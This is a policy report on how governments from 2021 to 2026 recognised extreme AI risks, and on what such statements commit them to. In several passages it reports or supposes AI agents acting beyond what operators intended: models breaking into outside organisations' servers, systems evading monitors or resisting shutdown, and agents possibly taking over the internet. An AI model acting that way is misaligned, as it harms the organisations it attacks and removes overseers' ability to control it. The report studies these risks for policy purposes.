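# Government recognition of extreme AI risks and what follows from it

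## What it means for a government to recognise an extreme AI risk

An extreme AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction, either through human misuse or through its own behaviour. A government recognises such a risk when someone entitled to speak for the state says that the danger is real enough to concern government, or when the state adopts a text that says so. Officials have made such statements since 2021, mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On 30 November 2026, for example, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards systems that could build themselves without human control.

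A government's statement that AI poses an extreme risk can make people safer only through the actions that follow, such as officials hiring experts, ministers preparing for emergencies, legislators writing rules for AI companies, and governments negotiating with each other. This report examines how such a statement leads to these actions and where that process fails.

### Misuse and loss of control

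In misuse, someone who wants to do harm uses AI to make it easier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides misuse involving biological and similar weapons into three stages: a model with the relevant capabilities, the release of the weapon, and mass injury and death. Some people already have the intent. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, hoping to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A lack of skill and material holds such groups back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argues that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over.

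People disagree about how much AI has already loosened the limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But an attacker still has to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Early trials that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no difference, while a later one found a substantial difference. Models have improved a good deal since then, and a decisive experiment would be hard to run because laws and treaties restrict research on making weapons.

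Attacks on computer systems, such as those of power grids or hospitals, are the other standard case of misuse. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September that the length of hacking and security tasks frontier models could reliably handle had doubled about every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. His figures came from the AI Security Institute, a British state body that tests advanced models (other countries have similar bodies, usually called AI safety institutes). Hacking skill also lets defenders find and repair weak points first, so greater capability does not translate directly into greater danger.

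Loss of control can happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only through extreme effort or losses, if at all. They think this would require systems that can undermine control, for instance by evading monitors and carrying out long plans, that have a propensity to do so, and that people have deployed somewhere with enough access to do damage.

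An AI system's propensity to resist its owners can arise by accident, even though hardly anyone sets out to build such a system. Researchers once trained an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location instead of the coin. In a far more capable system, a similar error could produce a goal that its makers never intended and that the system could not achieve if it were shut down.

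Some experts find human extinction by this route plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. That judgement soon became dated. Narayan reported incidents over the summer, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, in which agents left alone for hours or days took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. An agent that oversteps its task is far from a system nobody can stop, but the incidents are evidence about propensity. In November the institute warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits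 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Humans could also lose control gradually, as societies hand over too many decisions to AI, without any one system escaping. Chin counts sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. An official who speaks of "losing control" may mean either.

### Catastrophic, existential, extinction

Extinction risks are a subset of existential risks, which are a subset of catastrophic risks. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could not recover, with extinction as the most obvious example and a permanent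 dystopia as another.

An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow could be existential even if it killed no one.

The difference matters to a government because hospitals, stockpiles and evacuation plans help in a catastrophe that leaves survivors, while only prevention helps against extinction. Official and semi-official texts often blur the two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, a China-based international body, puts "catastrophic and existential risks" into one category and adds that the conditions that could trigger them remain insufficiently understood. A minister's endorsement of that category would not show which of the two risks worried the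 minister.

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, and governments have had that wording in front of them since. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and its signatories put that task in the same class as dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. The center now publishes the sentence under a blunter title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

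The statement is one sentence long because David Krueger, then at Cambridge, suggested that more people could agree to one sentence than to a longer letter. According to its preamble, it aims to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts share that concern. With common knowledge, each person who is worried knows that the others are too, and knows that they know. Scientists and politicians who keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish have less to fear once Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, have signed.

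The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, along with professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called in the same release for governments and the industry to confront the risk with as much effort as the world had given to nuclear war.

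Critics focused on the company signatures. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Others objected in 2023 that the signatories were still funding the research they warned about, and that talk of future machines distracted from harms already under way. It is reasonable to suspect company heads of promoting their products, since warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. That motive explains much less about the nuclear and pandemic specialists who signed, and the signatories' motives don't establish whether the danger is real.

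Governments responded cautiously. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this," but did not say that he agreed with it. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the country must mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, but she was speaking of risks in general. States went further that November in the Bletchley Declaration, the first joint text of its kind.

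### Five questions to ask of a statement

Statements by governments vary so much that the bare fact of recognition tells a reader little. Five questions sort them.

1. Who speaks? Ted Lieu signed the 2023 Statement as a member of the US House of Representatives, and in doing so committed nobody else; a lone legislator sits at the very edge of the definition. A minister can usually commit a department and a head of government the whole executive. A law carries the authority of the state until the legislature repeals it.

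2. Which danger does the speaker name? Somebody worried about biological weapons will want checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Somebody worried about loss of control has to look inside the companies that train the models. "Risks" in general point to neither.

3. How likely or how near is it? Officials rarely give a number. After a warning that AI could "kill all humans", the Irish minister Peter Burke answered that the risks must be assessed, as Burne (2026), in *Minister says AI risks will be assessed*, reported. That leaves every probability open, including a negligible one.

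4. Does the text create a duty? A binding rule is a legal duty with a sanction for breach, and a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. Burnham's announcement contains an instructive contrast. Under a bill that his government intends to pass, providers of essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. Of the companies that build frontier AI, he asked that they be transparent and responsible.

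5. How easily can the speaker withdraw it? Spoken positions move fast. Narayan's written statement of 7 September stands in the parliamentary record. On 28 September he met warnings of an extinction-level event with a call to build defences, in an account by Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Three days later, in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". On 2 December he suggested that he was worried about human extinction, according to Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. A person can hold all of these views at once. Still, anyone who heard only one of the remarks would have come away with a different idea of what the British government thinks, and he never had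 to revoke anything to move from one to the next.

### What does not count

A government's use of the word "superintelligence" doesn't reliably show that it recognises an extreme risk. The word ordinarily means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and a government that warned of it in that sense might well be recognising one. But since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, including spam filters. Earlier that month, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

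Funding AI research does not count as recognising an extreme risk either, unless someone states what the money is meant to prevent. Most governments fund AI for economic growth. A grant to build a faster model and a grant to test whether a model will obey its operators can appear under the same budget heading.

Governments most readily acknowledge harms such as bias and lost jobs. These can be serious. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. They also treat the labour market separately from loss of control, which is right because retraining schemes don't protect against a pathogen. A long official list of AI risks can still give little space to extreme ones. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identified 314 kinds of risk in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and in 16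 company policies. Its four broadest categories are system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Loss of control is not one of them. The study left out the company documents that track dangerous capabilities, and it can only show where official attention lay in 2024.

Expert reports are the hardest case. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayan wrote one of its forewords. Yet the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and the foreword names no particular danger. Qiao and colleagues also state that they do not speak for any country. A government that commissions such work has accepted that there is a question about the risk but has not yet taken a position on it.

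### A weak statement and a strong one

A government can recognise an extreme AI risk in anything from a minister's remark to a law. Suppose a radio presenter asks a junior minister about human extinction, and the minister replies, "It could go very badly wrong for all of us, and we take that seriously." Now suppose the legislature in another country finds that frontier AI could escape human control within five years and kill millions of people, and passes an act in response. Developers must tell the state's AI safety institute within 48 hours whenever a system resists shutdown, or face a fine, and the government must publish an emergency plan within six months. Burnham's announcement falls between these two invented examples.

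| | Radio remark | Act | Burnham, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A junior minister | The legislature | The head of government |
| Which danger | Things going "very badly wrong" | Loss of control, with millions dead | AI that improves itself beyond human control |
| How likely or near | Possible; no date | Possible within five years | Approaching; no date |
| Duty on AI developers | None | Report within 48 hours or pay a fine | None; a request to be transparent |
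| How to withdraw it | Another interview | A vote to repeal | Another speech, or another prime minister |

The radio interview gives civil servants no new instructions and company lawyers no text to review, though the remark may be useful later, if only to an opposition member who asks what "seriously" turned out to mean. Once the act passes, developers need staff who can recognise a reportable incident, the institute needs people to receive the reports, and an official has a deadline to meet. This can still go wrong if a developer decides that its system did not really "resist", or if the institute has nobody who can tell whether it did.

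A plan is a stated goal with named actors, legal powers, money, deadlines and triggers. A trigger is a condition agreed in advance, such as a measured capability or an incident, that sets off a specified action. Even the act is not quite a plan, because the hypothetical legislature provided no money and required reports of resistance to shutdown without deciding what anyone should do on receiving one.

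Burnham announced some of the measures that the act lacks. The Prime Minister's Office listed £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. It also announced a cabinet committee that he will chair. Its goal for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies is a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI systems and independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. It did not announce a legal power over those developers or a trigger for government action. If a developer told Burnham that its model had begun to build its own successor, the announcement would not commit him to any particular response.

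## What governments have said, from 2021 to 2026

In September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government published a National AI Strategy. Nearly all of it was about growth, skills and research, but ministers also wrote that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" it would bring to Britain and the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual work. It is non-aligned if it pursues aims that people did not intend. Scientists had worried about this since 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

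This early sentence does fairly well on the five questions. The whole government gave the view as its own instead of crediting it to worried experts, and the danger was specific. Ministers also gave the Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, the job of coordinating an assessment of long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Central government was to work with the security agencies and consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

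Ministers did not explain how a non-aligned system would do harm, how many people it might harm, or when. They asked nothing of the companies trying to build AGI. They said their "first focus" was the economic and social effects of systems that already existed.

The next British statement was issued jointly by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after they met on 24 May 2023. It listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". It did not specify which existential threats they meant, and the fact that they discussed such threats does not show that they believed in them. Six days later the three company heads signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which Sunak shared without endorsing.

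### Autumn 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, quoted the extinction sentence in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She credited it to the developers, academics and experts behind it, so she was reporting a warning, but she also drew policy from it. She called for a global framework of guardrails, governance and guided innovation, with an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. In the same part of the speech, she offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train AI models. The Commission's X account then posted the opening words of the sentence without quotation marks or attribution, which presented them as the Commission's own view.

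In a speech on 26 October announcing Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Sunak went further than he had in May. He quoted the extinction sentence and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", but added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He named a danger and indicated that it was very unlikely and not imminent, which is more than most officials have offered since.

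President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It defined the models of concern as those that might help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, power serious cyber-attacks, or evade human control through deception. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris said in a speech in London that AI-made bioweapons and similar threats could endanger the existence of humanity, and she demanded global action. But she also described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" This broadens the word so much that an official who promises to tackle existential risks has promised very little about extinction.

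### The Bletchley Declaration

Harris spoke on the day that 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit Sunak had called at Bletchley Park. The declaration's central sentence warns of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The signatories gave two causes, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation.

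The main achievement was the range of countries that signed. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia and the larger European states. China sent a vice minister of science and technology. By signing, countries that agreed on little else in 2023 accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it.

The signatories reached such broad agreement by keeping the wording vague. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It does not say how many deaths would count as "catastrophic", and "potential" covers any probability above zero. Loss of control is covered only by the phrase about alignment, which could also describe a chatbot that misunderstands its instructions. The declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, but no signatory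 promised to enforce it. Each remained free to classify risks in its own way and under its own laws. The firmest commitments were to study the risks together and to meet again.

### September 2026: the warnings

Over the next two years heads of government talked less about catastrophe and more about investment, most visibly at the Paris summit of February 2025. Incidents at AI companies revived the subject of catastrophe in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Observers cautioned, according to ABC News, that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

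In September, people inside the AI industry began to voice their fears publicly. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Ahmed, the post had 175 million views by the end of the month. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Microsoft founder Bill Gates said that AI in the wrong hands could lead to events that kill a billion people.

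These claims were different, and a government could accept one and reject another. Gates described misuse. Amodei described a loss of control that might be survivable, within a period short enough for the claim to be checked. Coxon's sentence was only about what his former colleagues believe, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that no experiment can confirm. Insiders see systems that the public doesn't, so their alarm is some evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the July break-ins, which anyone could investigate.

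### How governments replied

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on 10 September that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, though they did not regard the threat as imminent, according to a translation in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". She thought Beijing had a more immediate fear, that people would use AI to tear society apart before any rogue agent could. A Straits Times news report from the day before her column, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks the Anthropic researchers described. The two accounts can both be right, since a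 government may dislike talk of doomsday, particularly from American companies, and still prepare for some of the risks.

On 21 September, President Trump dismissed the warnings and assured Americans that "robots" would not be attacking them any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). The next day he told the UN General Assembly that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He called talk of AI's risks a hoax. In a post that month, quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His one worry was that the United States might fail to "win AI" and leave China ahead. On 29 September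 he signed the order that made the new name official, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies that day.

A group of mostly smaller powers took the opposite position. On 21 September, Norway and Finland launched an initiative to secure international control over AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The declaration called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory requirements before release. Wingate (2026) reported the following day, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, that Britain had not signed it.

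Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, spoke at the UN a few hours after Trump. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as quoted in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. According to a Norwegian agency report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he also said the world had to listen when the AI industry itself warned that its technology could threaten humanity. The official transcript, *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026), shows that early in the speech he described Russian disinformation and cyber-attacks on British institutions and added that "AI will multiply the threat". He ordered a new National Centre for Information Defence to deal with that threat, which British security officials already face every week, and offered to convene other countries on the threat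 to humanity.

Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, responded to Coxon's warning on 28 September, when Ahmed put it to him at the Labour Party's annual conference. "When people in labs tell you that they're very worried about this," he said, "you have to take that seriously." He said the risks had "only grown" and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He ranked cyber-attacks as his top concern, followed by the spread of tools that raise "biochemical risk", and then models that go beyond what humans have asked of them. He was much less persuaded about extinction. He said the "logical loops" needed to turn these concerns into an existential question were "quite significant and severe".

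This position is coherent and more informative than most. Narayan recognised misuse and a mild form of loss of control as present dangers, but set the extreme form aside because he thought the argument for it had too many steps. However, he didn't say which step he doubted. This matters because someone who thinks AI will never learn to evade its monitors needs different evidence from someone who thinks it will learn to but never have a motive. By 2 December, as described above, he had suggested that he was worried about human extinction after all.

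### "Too super"

Trump's own language shifted during the autumn. The Russian state outlet RT reported in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026) that by 15 October he was calling the technology super rather than artificial, and saying that it might sometimes become "too super" and that this needed watching. RT added that Trump had said the White House regards anyone who still uses the term "artificial intelligence" as an enemy, so some of this may have been banter about the new name. In November he used "too super" again, saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

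Trump said that something about AI needs watching, but he never said what happens when AI is too super. He could have meant a machine that escapes its operators, one that puts people out of work, or one that belongs to China, so it is unclear whether the remark counts as recognition of extreme risk. It is still a shift for a president who had called the risks a hoax weeks earlier. He was more concrete on 20 November, the day after he met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, when he said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. In September he had put the word "guardrails" in mocking quotation marks. China's published record of the meeting adds little detail.

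### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, three days before that meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and said that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Taken at face value, this states the risk of extinction more plainly than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it describes how extinction could happen.

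The essay's weight is disputed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the party's Central Committee and its editors are selective, so officials can at least take an essay there as a sign that the subject is safe to discuss. The timing may also matter, because the party was preparing for its leader to discuss AI with an American president and had a reason to put its concern on record. Nobody outside the party has shown that this was the motive.

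Sceptics can answer that the essay expresses the journal's own view, not a change of policy. jacquesthibs, who collected Chinese and foreign reactions to the essay, noted that some people may read it this way. He also pointed out that the essay does not call for slowing AI down. The key term, *zhineng baofa*, is less firm than the English suggests, because some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing the process the essay warns about. The AI developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

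So far, the sceptics have the stronger case on policy. A policy change would normally appear in a speech by Xi, a State Council document or an instruction to the companies, and the essay is none of these. But Sheehan's narrower claim still holds, because he was comparing the essay's language with earlier texts of similar standing, not predicting what Beijing would do. Two months after China complained of fearmongering, the ruling party's own journal published an essay expressing the same fear. This still falls just short of recognition by the Chinese government, since the journal represents the party and not the state. But the party directs the state, so government recognition may follow quickly.

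### The letter of 29 November

Unlike nearly all the earlier statements, Burnham's of 30 November relied on a warning from his own government. Von der Leyen and Sunak had quoted an open letter, and Burnham himself had cited the industry in September. On 30 November he read to Parliament's Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, from a four-page letter that the government's testers at the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. His office released the letter that afternoon.

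The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. It called it "highly uncertain" how far this process goes, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In the letter's conclusion, the institute said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It saw "potentially significant consequences for harm" and did not mention extinction.

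Public accounts dropped some of the institute's hedging. The Straits Times attributed to the institute the view that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), posted by the MP Liam Byrne, includes a transcript and the questions that prompted those words. In it, they are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the institute's letter. Burnham also told the committee that the world was at the tipping point, while in the quotation his office released, the world was still "approaching" it. He did read the institute's uncertainty aloud, but its experts were less sure about self-improving AI than the prime minister was.

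Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and did not want to alarm anybody. He said leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that "intervention is needed" and that the guardrails were missing, "to use President Trump's phrase". Byrne pressed him on whether the companies would accept outside checks, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on its safety work. Burnham replied by describing what the companies had told him, and did not indicate what he would do if they refused. His principles include independent experts, possibly working inside the companies.

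### Eight statements compared

| Statement | Who speaks | Which danger | How likely or near | Duty | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, September 2021 | The government | Non-aligned AGI | "Long term" | Officials to assess the risk | A new strategy |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Commission President, quoting experts | Extinction | Not given | None | Another speech |
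| Biden's order, October 2023 | The president | Weapons, cyber-attacks, AI that evades control | Not given | Developers report to the government | Another order |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, intended or not | "Potential" | None enforceable | Silence |
| Burnham at the UN, September 2026 | Head of government, citing the industry | Threat to humanity | No figure reported | None | Another speech |
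| Narayan, 28 September 2026 | A minister | Cyber-attacks, biochemical misuse, models that overstep | Growing now; existential case doubted | None | Another interview |
| Trump, October and November 2026 | The president | AI that is "too super" | "May be" | None | Another remark |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The ruling party's journal | AI with its own goals threatens human survival | Possible in an intelligence explosion | None | Another essay |

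Officials have been firmest about misuse. When they talk about extinction, they usually quote someone else. This is partly honest, since a prime minister has no private knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone, and partly convenient, since a politician who has only quoted an expert can later say the expert was wrong. The British letter makes this harder to do. Burnham can change his mind about what Coxon or Amodei said, but he would have to explain why he no longer believes an institute that his government funds and that he has publicly called a "global asset".

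Many governments have recognised extreme AI risks, but they have agreed on few shared words to describe them. The executives of Britain, the United States and the EU have each acknowledged an extreme danger at some point, and the Chinese state did so by signing at Bletchley. The strongest language, about human survival, comes from speakers acting alone. Texts with many signatories use the word "catastrophic" or refer to human control. The joint guardrails that Trump announced in Shenzhen might eventually change that. For now, the Bletchley sentence is the clearest case of the United States and China endorsing the same words about an AI catastrophe.

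Biden's order was the only one of the eight that put a legal duty on developers, and the only one that a later leader had to revoke. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He has called the risks a hoax, but he did not have to do anything about the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States signed under Biden, because it had never required anything that he needed to stop doing. Governments can easily adopt or abandon statements that require so little of them. In the autumn of 2026 most of the movement was towards recognition. Trump, Narayan and the Chinese party press all sounded more worried by the end of November or early December than they had in September.

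## Why recognition is thought to come first

Campaigners work hard to get more of these statements, even though most of them asked very little of governments. They reason that a cabinet can deal with only a few large problems at once, and that AI competes for its attention with hospitals, wars and energy prices. An official who wants to spend money on AI safety, use a legal power in a new way or impose costs on a company has to give colleagues a reason. If the government has never said that AI could cause a catastrophe, the official must win that argument first, often against a finance ministry reluctant to spend the money and a business ministry that wants to keep companies happy.

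Once the prime minister has said the danger is real, officials can quote the statement, and people outside the government can use it too. An opposition member can ask what ministers have done about a danger they called real, and an auditor can compare their spending with what they said. Byrne's questions to Burnham on 30 November were of this kind.

Some advocates claim only that recognition makes costly safety measures more likely, while others claim that governments will take no serious measures without it. The second claim is much easier to refute, because a single serious measure passed for another reason would disprove it.

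### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that governments rarely notice a problem, look for a solution and then adopt it, in that order. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a new statistic or a disaster. In the second, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Policy changes when the three meet, at a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a lot depends on "policy entrepreneurs", who have a proposal ready and push it through in time.

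Kingdon separated conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think the government should do something about. An official statement about extreme AI risk helps turn a condition into a problem. In his account, problems are one of three streams, alongside policy and politics, so a government could sincerely recognise the risk and still do nothing because nobody has drafted a workable law or the politics are wrong. Biden's executive order shows how much the politics matter. Trump cancelled it even though the case for making developers report to the government was about the same as it had been the day before.

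The theory also predicts that a proposal can be drafted before recognition and held until it comes. According to *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, followed this strategy. It mainly prepared legislation, talked to people about it and got ready for a crisis, with little hope that Congress would pass the legislation right away. Congress already has many drafts, but *From Proposals to Enactment* found that only 4.23% of American AI bills reach any final outcome. The paper attributes this to procedural bottlenecks, though most bills on every subject die in Congress.

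A British amendment would have reversed the usual order if Parliament had accepted it, because the law would have come first and forced the government to take a view on the risk. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it in March 2026 with help from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. He attached it to a cyber security bill that was already moving, as Kingdon's entrepreneurs do. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened vital infrastructure, national security or many lives, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* It would also require the minister to report on what could cause such an emergency, and to consider superintelligent AI among the possible causes. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

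### Naming a threat to survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave official words a larger role in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitisation theory. They argue that an issue becomes a matter of security when a speaker with enough standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts this. Without that acceptance, the attempt fails. With it, people will tolerate measures they would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of ordinary rules. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, and leaves open whether the threat is real.

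For AI, the theory predicts that a warning from a head of government will have more effect than the same warning from a company's former employee, however many people read the employee's post. It also predicts that recognition will matter most for drastic steps, such as closing data centres or stopping a company from training a model. Burnham's recognition on 30 November was only partial, since he asked for no emergency powers.

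How states respond depends on what the speaker says is under threat. If AI threatens humanity, rival states have a reason to slow down together, but if a rival's AI threatens the nation, the same sense of emergency is a reason to speed up and keep secrets. Trump's worry that China might "win AI" is about a threat to the nation, and it could justify unusual measures just as well as a threat to humanity could. Wæver himself thought it usually better to handle issues through ordinary politics, because emergencies cut debate short.

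British campaigners want the government to call superintelligence a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the push with ControlAI. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition with guardrails, as well as "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. She may well get the investment without the guardrails, since ministers like funding AI for other reasons.

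### Counting the convinced

In his 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, argues that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures and don't apply them. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would reach 59%. Governments still do not require synthetic DNA firms to check who is ordering what, although experts have long recommended it and the American government's AI plan mentions it. Segerie thinks such measures go unused mainly because most AI policymakers do not believe in the danger and have never had a serious conversation about it.

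Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 they are convinced that AI poses existential risks, at Level 2 they actively push for safety, and at Level 3 they keep pushing even when they are alone or lose something by it. Segerie accepted a commenter's finer eight-step scale, which separates agreeing in private from saying so on the record. The distinction matters for recognition because officials can't quote a minister who has agreed only in private.

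By his count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He rated those discussions Level 0 or 1, and counted roughly three members at Level 3. The totals come from an advocacy group's tracker, while the levels are his own judgement. He also wrote that the number doubles about every 5.5 months. That cannot be true of the whole period, because going from five members to 40 takes only three doublings, or roughly one a year. The faster rate might describe recent months, but it is not a sound basis for predicting when Congress will be convinced.

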